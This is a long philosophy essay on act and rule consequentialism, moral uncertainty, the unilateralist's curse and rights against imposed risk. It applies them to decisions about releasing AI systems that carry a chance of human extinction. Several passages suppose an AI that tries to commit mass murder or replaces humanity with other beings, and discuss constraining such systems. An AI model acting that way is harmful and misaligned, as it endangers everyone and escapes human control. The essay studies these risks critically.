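An act consequentialist ranks acts by their results. A rule consequentialist ranks sets of rules by what would result if people generally accepted them. As the database PhilPapers explains, rule consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if the best set of rules permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version by the philosopher George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that moral rules exist to benefit everyone, but that we should look only to the rule when we act.

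An act consequentialist counts patients' fear of being killed for their organs only if news of such a killing is likely to get out. A rule consequentialist forbids even a secret killing, because a rule that allowed secret killings would frighten patients just as much.

The philosopher R. M. Hare kept act consequentialism but still saw a use for rules. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) contrasts an archangel, who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses and can instantly work out what is best for everyone affected, with a "prole", a name from George Orwell's *1984*, who cannot reason this way and has to follow simple principles learned from other people. Hare thought everyone is a bit of both. He argued that we need the archangel's kind of thinking to choose our principles and to decide between them when they conflict. Otherwise we should mostly follow them, because we rarely have time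 to do better and because we "cook" our reasoning to suit ourselves, as when a man in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will do him a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone.

Hare did not want people to treat these principles as rules of thumb, like those a navigator can break without regret. In the film *The Cruel Sea*, a commander drops depth charges on an enemy submarine, knowing they will kill shipwrecked sailors in the water. He is in anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he were not, even if he did the right thing.

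Hare can therefore answer cases like the surgeon's by saying that our horror at the operation is a sound reaction that we learned for ordinary life, but is little evidence about a bizarre case in which killing really would be best. He compares people who reject a principle because of such cases to drivers who refuse to wear seat belts because a belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one.

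The comparison works because the injuries are about equally bad in both kinds of collision. Hare himself says we must consider the size of the effects as well as how often they occur. A rule that saves one life in each of 9,999 cases does more harm than good if it leads to a million deaths in the next one. Catastrophes are therefore the hardest cases for anyone who defends a rule by its usual results.

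McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that simple principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed. If so, people would very often have to reason like Hare's "archangel", who works out the best act in each case without relying on such principles, and they would have many chances to bias the answer in their own favor.

### Corrupted hardware

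Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book with Nate Soares prompted Bostrom's paper, worries about a more specific bias. In his October 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that evolution shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for the group. Would-be rulers who believed they were morally better than the old ones, and then enjoyed the same privileges, would have left more descendants. If so, a person's feeling that everyone would be better off with them in charge is poor evidence that it is true.

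Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit it. He avoids the milder wording "even when it *seems* beneficial", because people would reply that in their case it really is.

He still thinks that results determine what is right. He says it would be right to kill one to save five in a society of AIs that estimated accurately and had no tendency to be corrupted by power. Beings with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

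The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, but the argument depends only on the bias existing. The argument applies more to people who stand to gain power. A surgeon who kills a patient to save five strangers gains no power by it, so this bias is no reason to distrust him. The head of a company that would control a superintelligence would gain a great deal of power, and so would an official who demands emergency powers to stop her. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to be free of the bias because it would not have evolved as humans did. That is less reassuring now that developers train AI systems on human writing, from which a system might learn the same bias.

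### Betting the world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered an imaginary bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruism. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided humanity would not have colonized the new Earth anyway. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence", referring to an old puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings.

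Each bet multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Bets played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every bet is won | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 1 in 400 trillion | about 1,100 trillion | 2.69 |

After ten bets the expected value has risen 22%, but almost certainly nothing is left. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so she never has a reason to stop, and if she never stops she will eventually lose everything. Judging whole policies rather than single bets does not help her, because a policy of ten bets has a higher expected value than a policy of nine.

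This is a strong reason to doubt risk neutrality about total welfare, but consequentialists don't have to be risk-neutral. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, expected utility theory allows an outcome with twice the welfare to have less than twice the utility. If utility is the square root of the number of Earths, two Earths are worth 1.41, and the bet is worth 0.51 × 1.41 = 0.72, less than the one Earth we already have. Someone with these values would refuse the bet unless the chance of winning was above 71%.

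Such caution also has awkward results. It is hard to see why saving a person's life should matter less because many other people are already safe. And if the value of saving lives has an upper limit, then for some number of people, a 50% chance of saving them all is better than a 49.5% chance of saving any greater number, however large.

The bet also appeals only to people who count the creation of new people as a benefit. On a person-affecting view, a second Earth does not benefit the people on this one, so they would be accepting a 49% chance of death for no gain. Bostrom's launch is different because the people at risk might themselves live much longer.

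Even a risk-neutral player needs accurate odds. The expected gain is zero when the chance of winning is 50%, so the bet has a negative expected value if she has overestimated her chances by more than one percentage point. Bankman-Fried raised the question of how anyone would know the odds but put it aside for the sake of the hypothetical, which nobody facing a real risk of extinction can do.

Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quotes a courtroom report in which the judge brought up Bankman-Fried's willingness to flip a coin for life on Earth. His answer to a thought experiment is weak evidence of why he committed fraud. The judge also said that the money was not Bankman-Fried's to use, an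 objection about property that would hold even if every investment had paid off.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each take a risk on everyone's behalf, the result can be bad even if none of them is selfish or biased. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. In effect, the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone. In a real case from 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner who thought they would do little harm did so.

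If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be safe, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five people and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 people it is 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their information, become more cautious in their estimates, or defer to the group, for example by taking a vote. Someone who defers may still believe the others are wrong. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut the risk from 41% to 10%, and a majority vote would cut it to 0.9%.

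These figures change if the errors are correlated, as they would be if all five people relied on the same flawed study. In the middle row below, the five share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half.

| How the five people judge | Any one of them can go ahead | One person decides | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Together half the time | 25% | 10% | 5% |
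| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation thus weakens the curse but also makes voting less useful. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a majority that follows the same guru, whose agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. The table also assumes that each person's chance of error stays at 10%. A fashionable mistake may raise that chance for everyone at once, and then even a unanimous vote doesn't protect against error.

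Another LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that the curse depends on people acting naively on their own impressions. A careful scientist would reason that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others probably all think publication is dangerous, so she should keep quiet. But if everyone reasons like this, she can't infer their views from their silence. The stable solution is for each scientist who favors publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time and consider wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding equally bad, that is about 15% of the time. The risk of a mistaken publication then no longer approaches certainty as the group grows, though a majority vote still does far better.

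Deferring to the group would also have silenced some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found it embarrassing that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church. They suggested that the successes of past mavericks may amount to one lucky bet on science rather than many separate ones. Armstrong (2016) replied to the published paper that society often makes good use of individual error, as when it encourages entrepreneurs who will probably fail. This is a good defense of starting a company, where failure mostly hurts the people who took the risk, but a poor one of publishing the recipe for airborne HIV, which would endanger everyone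 else.

When anyone can block a project, the curse instead makes good projects too likely to be stopped. If five countries each have a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them stops it. The argument therefore supports group decisions more directly than it supports caution. It favors caution when a mistaken launch would be permanent but the group could later reverse a mistaken veto.

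### Uncertainty about morality itself

Someone may also be unsure whether consequentialism is true. She could follow whichever theory she finds most likely, but that can be reckless. Suppose she is 51% sure that a species of animal doesn't matter morally, and she can give a human some trivial benefit by doing the animals massive harm. It seems wrong to ignore the 49% chance that the animals do matter.

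A popular alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given theory. We multiply it by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results for all the theories we take seriously.

Take a surgeon who is 90% sure of consequentialism and 10% sure of deontology. If consequentialism is true, operating gains four lives. If deontology is true, operating is worse than letting the five die by some amount W, which we can try to measure in lives. He should operate only if

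0.9 × 4 > 0.1 × W

so he should leave the young man alone if W is more than 36. With Nagel's suggested threshold of fifty deaths, W would be 45. Even a fairly convinced consequentialist might therefore have to respect the young man's rights.

Neither theory specifies what W is. Many deontologists do not measure wrongness in lives, and some do not think it comes in amounts at all. One proposal is to use something that has value under both theories as a common unit. Another is to rescale the theories so that their scores vary equally across all possible acts, but this requires measuring the set of all possible acts, and there may be no principled way to do that. Some philosophers think the problem has no solution. Others think a person's uncertainty about morality does not affect what she ought to do, just as sincerely believing a false moral theory does not excuse her.

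Theories are easier to compare when they agree about the value of a life and disagree only about whose lives count. Suppose a woman is 99% sure of the person-affecting view and gives a 1% probability to the view that 10¹⁶ future people count too. She can launch an AI a year early, which would save 62 million lives but add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If future people count, the added risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Weighted by her 1% probability, that is 100 million lives, more than the 62 million she would save. She should therefore wait, even though she is almost certain that future people don't count.

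Hedging favors restraint in both examples, but it can also favor drastic action, because the theory with the largest numbers tends to determine the result. By the same calculation, the woman should imprison an innocent researcher if this would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, unless the wrong she does him outweighs 100 million lives. Hedging could also favor an early launch if she assigns even a small probability to an AI civilization being far better than a human one, as Barnett suggests it might be.

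In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The Jansenist rule cannot help someone decide whether to launch, because both launching and waiting have some chance of being wrong.

### When the results are clear

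If a rule matters only because of its results, it is hard to see why anyone should keep it when breaking it would clearly do more good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* calls this objection "rule worship". Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, describes it as half of a dilemma. If rule consequentialists add an exception whenever one would improve results, their rules end up allowing whatever act consequentialism allows, but if they refuse, they seem to care about something besides results.

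A consequentialist can defend firm rules by pointing out that exceptions have drawbacks. People have to learn the rules, apply them under pressure and trust one another to keep them. If the rule were "do not kill, unless it is clearly for the best," people could talk themselves into killings it does not allow, and their neighbors, knowing this, would trust them less.

Brad Hooker, the rule consequentialist whom Card discusses, answers the second half by denying that his theory starts from a duty to maximize the good. He accepts the theory because it fits and explains the moral convictions we already have. This removes the contradiction, but it gives a reader who started out caring only about results no reason to follow him. Hooker's ideal rules also include a duty to prevent disasters, which can override the others. His view is therefore close to threshold deontology, and it is just as hard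 to say how bad a disaster must be to override the other rules.

Hare accepts that principles sometimes have to give way. He discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which a man can save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. Hare thinks a decent person might rightly shoot, though with the greatest repugnance. Yudkowsky considers replying that no human can ever be certain enough that killing one person will save five, but admits this seems to him like a dodge.

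Human error is also a weaker reason for firm rules than it first appears. Suppose people who are convinced that killing one person will save n others are right with probability r. Acting on such convictions saves an average of r × n lives for each person killed, so if only these deaths count, a ban gives better results only when

r < 1/n

When five lives are at stake, people would have to be wrong more than 80% of the time for the ban to be justified. When a million are at stake, they would have to be wrong more than 999,999 times in a million.

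A consequentialist can reply that r falls as n rises, because imagining a catastrophe is much easier than showing that one killing would prevent it. She can add that such killings provoke revenge and imitation, and destroy the trust people need to face a real emergency together. These are good reasons to refuse almost anyone who claims that he must kill to save the world. But they no longer apply if he is right and can show it, and Hare thinks she should then help him and feel terrible about doing so.

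## Whether a right against harm covers risk of harm

A company that releases a dangerous technology may kill nobody, whereas a man who must kill someone to save the world knows that his victim will die. People who believe in rights therefore have to say whether we have a right only not to be harmed, or also a right not to be put at risk of harm.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, shows that problems arise whether or not a right against harm also covers risk. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. The sleeper has suffered no harm, yet the gunman seems to have violated his rights. No amount of fun could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and a court could punish it. Making toast also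 carries some risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. A right only against harm would mean that the gunman violated no right, while a right against any risk would mean that everyone who makes toast or drives violates other people's rights.

The obvious compromise, a right against high risks only, fails to rule out some wrongful risks. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and the gunman has 100,000 six-shooters with a single bullet among them. If he picks one at random and fires it at the sleeper, the chance of a death is one in 600,000, which is below the limit. Yet a bystander may still knock the gun out of his hand, but may not forcibly stop someone from using a toaster. A satisfactory account therefore has to condemn the gunman however many six-shooters he owns, while still permitting people to make toast.

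### Paying for the damage

Nozick admitted that risk posed a serious problem for his side constraints. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considered letting people do risky things on condition that they compensate anyone they injure. He did not think compensation could justify every risk, because people would live in fear of injuries that no money could make up for. He also thought a society may stop someone from taking risks if he could never pay for the damage, but must then compensate him for the disadvantage. If it forbids an epileptic to drive, it should help him get around in other ways.

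The man making toast passes this test if he can pay for any fire he causes. The test makes it harder to condemn the gunman, because he has injured nobody and so owes the sleeper nothing. Nozick suggested that mining, trains and driving, unlike Russian roulette, are a normal and important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that roulette would be no better in a society that valued it as a custom.

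Thomson doubted that there is any right against risk. She disliked the idea that a driver infringes a pedestrian's rights by driving past her and exposing her to a tiny chance of death. She also considered and rejected a right against high risks only. One could then say that the gunman acts wrongly without violating the sleeper's rights. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives a good reason to resist this view. Rude people act wrongly too, but nobody may use force to stop them. A bystander may use force against the gunman, and the natural explanation is that the gunman is about to violate someone's rights.

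### A right against every risk

McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, but denies that this right forbids driving. Suppose you are away on vacation and I suddenly need a little of a drug that you own to save my life. I may take it, but I must compensate you afterward, which suggests that I infringed your right even though I did nothing wrong. The heavier the burden an infringement puts on the right's owner, the more good it must do to be permissible. If you had needed the drug to stay alive yourself, it would have been wrong for me to take it.

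McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so a small benefit can justify a tiny risk. Speeding might be justified to get a critically injured person to the hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is normally so bad that no benefit could justify it.

On this account, the man with the toaster infringes his neighbor's right, but does so permissibly. Smith objects that rights have little weight if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy suspects that this worry is a remnant of the mistaken idea that rights are absolute. He also thinks we don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough.

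McCarthy presents a harder case. He compares a man who drives every Sunday purely for pleasure with one who gets the same pleasure from firing a million-chamber revolver at his neighbor Jones. Each exposes Jones to a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the burdens and benefits are equal. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in intention, because only the gunman means to endanger Jones.

Smith gives two counterexamples. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he will fire the revolver at his neighbor. He only wants the toast and may even regret the danger, but he is hardly better than the original gunman. In the second, a man makes toast he doesn't want, just to expose a neighbor to a tiny risk of fire. His motive is nasty, but the neighbor may not break his fingers to stop him.

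Even the Sunday drive is harder to justify than McCarthy thinks. Like the flu vaccine, it shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about 21 minutes. If the drive gives an hour's pleasure, its benefit is at most about three times the burden on Jones, but McCarthy says the benefit probably has to be much greater than the burden.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk burdens a person even if it comes to nothing, because it reduces her autonomy. If someone hides a trap on a path, a walker loses a safe route even if she never steps on the trap. In the same way, the gunman takes away the sleeper's chance of a safe night, which explains why the sleeper has a complaint although he never woke up. But the man making toast also leaves his neighbor a little less safe, so Oberdiek still needs a way to tell serious losses of safety from trivial ones.

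Making the right stricter leads to stranger results. The philosopher William D'Alessandro has pointed out that a strict ban on harm without consent would count against having children, because every child will be hurt and eventually die, and no child agrees to be born. Parents can answer that life is a benefit overall, but this lets benefits justify harm without consent, which the ban forbids. The rule was meant to protect people from a reckless gamble, but if everyone obeyed it, the human species would end in about a century.

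### Disasters that need no explanation

Smith's own solution is to measure risk by how much explanation a harm would need, as well as by how probable it is. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so if it is in the one that lines up with the barrel and the sleeper dies, the death needs no special explanation, just as the winning lottery numbers need none. But if a neighbor dies because someone made toast, we want to know about the wiring, the gas supply and why nobody raised the alarm.

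Smith calls this normic risk. He ranks an act's possible outcomes by how abnormal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal outcome that includes it. The sleeper's death has an abnormality of zero no matter how many revolvers the gunman owns, while a fatal toaster fire has a high abnormality. On Smith's account, people have a right against others exposing them to harms whose abnormality is below some limit.

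This gives the right verdict in both cases. Smith still accepts probability as a measure of one kind of risk, and agrees that doubling the number of revolvers halves that risk. He tentatively suggests that normalcy matters because it affects responsibility. If a man makes toast and faulty wiring starts a fatal fire, he is not fully responsible for the death, but a gunman is fully responsible for a death he causes, even if it was very unlikely.

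The account is less convincing when a risk falls on many people. In a case that McCarthy and Smith both discuss, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. In Smith's version, if he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, a million people downstream each face a one-in-a-million chance, and the probability that at least one of them is harmed is about 63%. If the limit is set between one in a thousand and one in a million, a right against high risks protects the neighbor but none of the people downstream. McCarthy's right protects them all, so he can say that using the river is worse.

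Smith can say the same if some people downstream would normally swallow a dangerous dose. But suppose a high fence and the threat of prosecution keep people away from the river. A poisoning would then need a special explanation, so using the river might not violate anyone's rights. This holds even if so many people live nearby that the chance of a poisoning is still 63%. Smith accepts this and suggests that anyone who still thinks the river is worse must have a reason other than individual rights.

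Smith's system fails to add up the risks of abnormal harms, although their probabilities accumulate. A factory might have a thousand possible faults, each of which would need a special explanation and has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a fatal explosion. The chance of an explosion would be 63%, but the normic risk would be no higher than that of the most normal fault. People living next to the factory would surely think they had a complaint. Smith mentions that one could accept both a right against probable harms and a right against normal ones. This would protect the neighbors, but it requires a limit on probability after all.

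### Two skiers

Probability limits are a particular problem for absolutists. Huemer illustrates their options with the rule that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. If the rule forbids punishment whenever there is any chance of innocence, no court can convict anyone. If it forbids punishment only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is for the rule to forbid punishment when the probability of innocence is above some limit.

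The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against this third option in 2006 with a story about two skiers. Each is skiing down a different slope and will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. According to your moral theory, you may kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who threatens them by accident. You are fairly sure that both skiers are acting deliberately.

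Suppose that the limit is 5%, and that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

which is above the limit. So you may do each of two things but not both.

Judging each shot as a separate act doesn't seem to avoid this problem, which philosophers call the agglomeration problem. Suppose you could hit both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 7.84% risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

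Two acts can each be harmless on their own but wrong together. In Huemer's example, cutting either the red wire or the blue one defuses a bomb, but cutting both makes it explode. The first cut changes what the second will do, whereas shooting one skier doesn't change the effects of shooting the other. Huemer's principle is that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, doing both is also right.

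An absolutist could apply the limit to the total risk from everything a person does. A juror who had once voted to convict a man with a 4% chance of innocence would then be close to the limit, and at her next trial she would have to demand a higher standard of proof than the juror beside her. A limit on the total risk from the whole legal system would be even harder to meet. If courts convicted only people whose chance of innocence was 0.005%, a thousandth of the limit, they would still punish about 50 innocent people in a million convictions.

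### One person at a time

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to the skier case by arguing that rights belong to individuals. Each skier has a right that you not expose him to a risk above the limit, and you respect both rights because each skier has only a 4% chance of being innocent. The combined risk violates no further right, because the two skiers together are not a third person with rights. By the same reasoning, criminal courts are permissible even though they are certain to punish some innocent people, because they expose each innocent person to only a small risk.

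Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. In this example, the limit is 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk of wrongly killing any one person | Expected number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
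| Let a computer pick one of ten cities of a million civilians and destroy it | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If only the risk to each individual matters, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a similar case. You want to drive to a store for new running shoes, but officials tell you that starting your car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill exactly one of the world's seven billion people. Nobody faces a risk of more than one in seven billion, but you obviously should not drive.

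These cases show that an individual limit can permit terrible things when the danger is spread over many people. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply also doesn't solve the original problem when the same person bears every risk. If two acts each expose you to a 4% chance of wrongful death, your total risk is 7.84%, and someone who does both violates only your right. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer than those in which different people bear the risks.

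They are not rare when a technology threatens everyone. Suppose developers release a series of AI systems, each with an independent 2% chance of killing all humans. The chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

With a 5% limit, each release is permissible on its own, but the third takes the total risk over the limit, and after 35 the chance of survival is below 50%. The risk to each person is the same as the risk that somebody dies, because every disaster kills everyone.

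To keep the total risk from 35 releases under 5%, each would have to carry a risk below about 0.15%. Alternatively, if the risk started at 2% and halved with every release, the total would never reach 4%, however many releases there were.

These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they may not be. There may instead be a 2% chance that all such systems are deadly and a 98% chance that none are. The first release would then show which is true, and 35 releases would be no more dangerous than one. But surviving a weak system is little evidence that people would survive a much stronger one, so a developer who relies on this argument needs evidence that the next system resembles the last.

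It is also unclear which risks a limit on total risk should count. Once humanity has survived 34 releases, those dangers are past, and the next release still adds only a 2% risk. A developer who considers only the next release will always find it permissible, while one who also counts earlier releases will eventually have to stop because of past risks that never led to disaster. The best time to apply the limit is when the developer is deciding whether to begin a series of releases.

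### Endangering as a kind of act

Tenenbaum's theory can explain why such a course of action must be judged in its own right. He thinks deontologists were wrong to copy consequentialists in multiplying values by probabilities. Multiplying makes sense for a consequentialist, who has something to maximize. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that a 30% chance of telling a lie is 30% as disrespectful as telling one.

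He proposes that moral rules apply to kinds of act, and that endangering someone is a different kind of act from killing him or from exposing him to a trivial risk. A theory might contain these rules:

- Do not kill.
- Do not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
- You may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

Which rule applies depends only partly on probability. Tenenbaum describes himself as a poor driver and a truly terrible shot. A passenger might be more likely to die on a ride with him than he would be to hit someone he fired at from ten meters away. Even so, only the shooting counts as endangering. The gunman and the man making toast differ in the same way.

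The stakes can also change which act a person performs. The owner of a llama that never spits charges children to pet it. He then learns that one girl has an allergy so severe that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. Tenenbaum thinks the owner may no longer count as *knowing* that the llama won't spit, even though the llama hasn't changed. Letting the girl pet it would now be endangering her for profit. If Tenenbaum is right, hardly any developer could claim to know that a system will not kill everyone, since no stakes are higher. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge depends on the stakes.

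Tenenbaum illustrates repeated risks with a man who brings his dog to an office where one coworker, he doesn't know who, is dangerously allergic to it. The only real danger is that the coworker will get stuck in the elevator with the dog. The man may bring the dog occasionally. Then he becomes the elevator operator and takes the dog up and down all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but the coworker could fairly say that an accident was bound to happen sooner or later. The man would be wrong to bring the dog every day, though he could still bring it once in a while.

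Tenenbaum therefore accepts that a series of permissible acts can be wrong as a whole, which Huemer considered a paradox. He finds the same pattern in choices about one's own life. Someone may sensibly cycle to a concert through bad traffic and yet decide not to cycle to work there every day for ten years, because the total risk of a serious accident would be too high.

Tenenbaum's theory fits the repeated releases well, since the developer who plans 35 of them endangers everyone even if one release would not. The theory is less helpful to people who disagree about whether a 2% risk of extinction counts as trivial, because Tenenbaum offers no calculation that would settle the question. It also works best when one person or company is responsible for the whole series, because if 35 companies each release one system, none of them has adopted the dangerous policy.

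### Decision rules for absolutists

Other philosophers think deontologists can have a precise theory of risk. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive the limit on probability from stochastic dominance, a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 but only the first can pay $2.

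In Tarsney's main example, you have tickets to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You can't remember whether you did, and you can't reach her. Apart from any promise, you would rather watch the game. For an absolutist, though, keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom.

| | You promised | You did not promise |
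|---|---|---|
| Help her paint | Best | Third best |
| Go to the game | Worst | Second best |

If the chance that you promised is 50%, each option has a 50% chance of at least the second-best result. Only painting can lead to the best result, and it cannot lead to the worst. So painting dominates, and you should help your friend. If the chance is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of at least the second-best result, while painting has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The 50% limit therefore follows from the order of the four results, without anyone having to pick a number.

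In a variation, there is a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and make the afternoon miserable, and the limit falls to 40%. But Tarsney agrees that either figure is far too high for a judge who might be punishing an innocent man. He presents the limit as the minimum caution required of a deontologist, and allows for stricter principles.

Tarsney deals with the skiers by judging each choice separately. You face two choices, whether to shoot the first skier and whether to shoot the second, even if you carry out both with one bullet. But suppose your only options are to kill both with one bullet or to spare both. You now face a single choice, with a 7.84% risk. With a 5% limit, you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

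He thinks absolutists must accept something equally strange, and argues for this in a chain of small steps. Surely one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten people. Then a thousand people, acting separately, may each do the same. One person may also do it a thousand times, whether on separate occasions, all at once, or with a single button that has the same effect as a thousand separate ones. It should make no difference if the separate buttons are removed, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, or if she knows their names. But she is then knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney would reject the step where the separate buttons are removed and the thousand choices become one. For repeated releases, this is the wrong step to reject, because each release is a separate choice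 and so his method never adds the risks together.

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that some kinds of absolutism can avoid these problems and others cannot. A theory on which whether an act is forbidden doesn't depend on the alternatives needs a fixed limit on risk, and enough permissible risks can always add up to more than that limit. Such a theory also gives no guidance when every option is over the limit. Suppose that leaving a faulty reactor running has a 60% chance of killing people and shutting it down has a 6% chance. A 5% limit forbids both, although shutting it down is plainly better.

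Lee-Stronach finds two rules that pass his tests. One, the lexicographic rule, compares options first by how much wrongdoing they can be expected to involve, and considers benefits only to break ties. It implies that we should shut down the reactor. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the rule would also require us to minimize the probability of wrongdoing, no matter what benefits we give up. For example, you may not drive your friend to the airport if staying at home is even slightly less likely to kill a pedestrian.

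The second rule caps the moral value of benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts for minus 1,000. Nobody may then do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but anyone may take a risk of up to 10% of killing one if that would save enough lives. This rule keeps the absolute ban and still allows driving.

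Lee-Stronach argues that the upper limit has a moral basis and is not just a mathematical device. In his view, the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it, so happiness that a society secures by torturing a child has little or no moral value. This explains fairly well why benefits count for less when they come from wrongdoing, but not why saving the millionth person should add less than saving the tenth, which the rule also requires.

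Both rules solve the problem of the skiers but not that of the sleeper. They evaluate an act by its possible results and their probabilities, so they treat firing a revolver with enough chambers as no worse than making toast. The sleeper woke up unharmed, as he would have done if the gunman had stayed at home, so his complaint depends on how likely he was to be harmed. A penalty for recklessness could reflect this, but standard expected utility theory does not let the value of a result depend on how likely it was.

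Mitchell Barrington has also worked on rules for absolutists. His thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), includes a paper on what he calls filtered maximization. The name suggests a procedure that first removes forbidden options and then picks the best of the rest. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), Barrington recommends training AI systems with absolute constraints. He thinks an AI that tries to commit mass murder is more likely to have badly wrong goals than to have correctly worked out that the killing would do the most good. A constraint could also stop it from replacing humanity with a larger number of happier beings. Even a consequentialist has good reason to accept such constraints. But a system that would never knowingly kill anyone might still take a 4% chance of killing everyone, unless its constraints also cover risk.

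### The risk of killing everyone

Suppose a company can release an AI system that will either kill everyone or do an enormous amount of good, or it can keep the system switched off at no risk. The accounts differ widely on when they forbid the release.

| Account | Forbids the release if the risk of extinction is |
|---|---|
| A right against harm only | 100% |
| McCarthy's right, if the benefit must be ten times the burden and success adds 1,360 years of life | above 77% |
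| Tarsney's dominance principle, with nothing added | 50% or more |
| Upper limit on benefits, killing everyone costs 1,000 points | above 9% |
| Fixed limit of 5%, for each person or in total | above 5% |
| Upper limit on benefits, each death costs 1,000 points | above one in 80 billion |
| Lexicographic rule | above zero |
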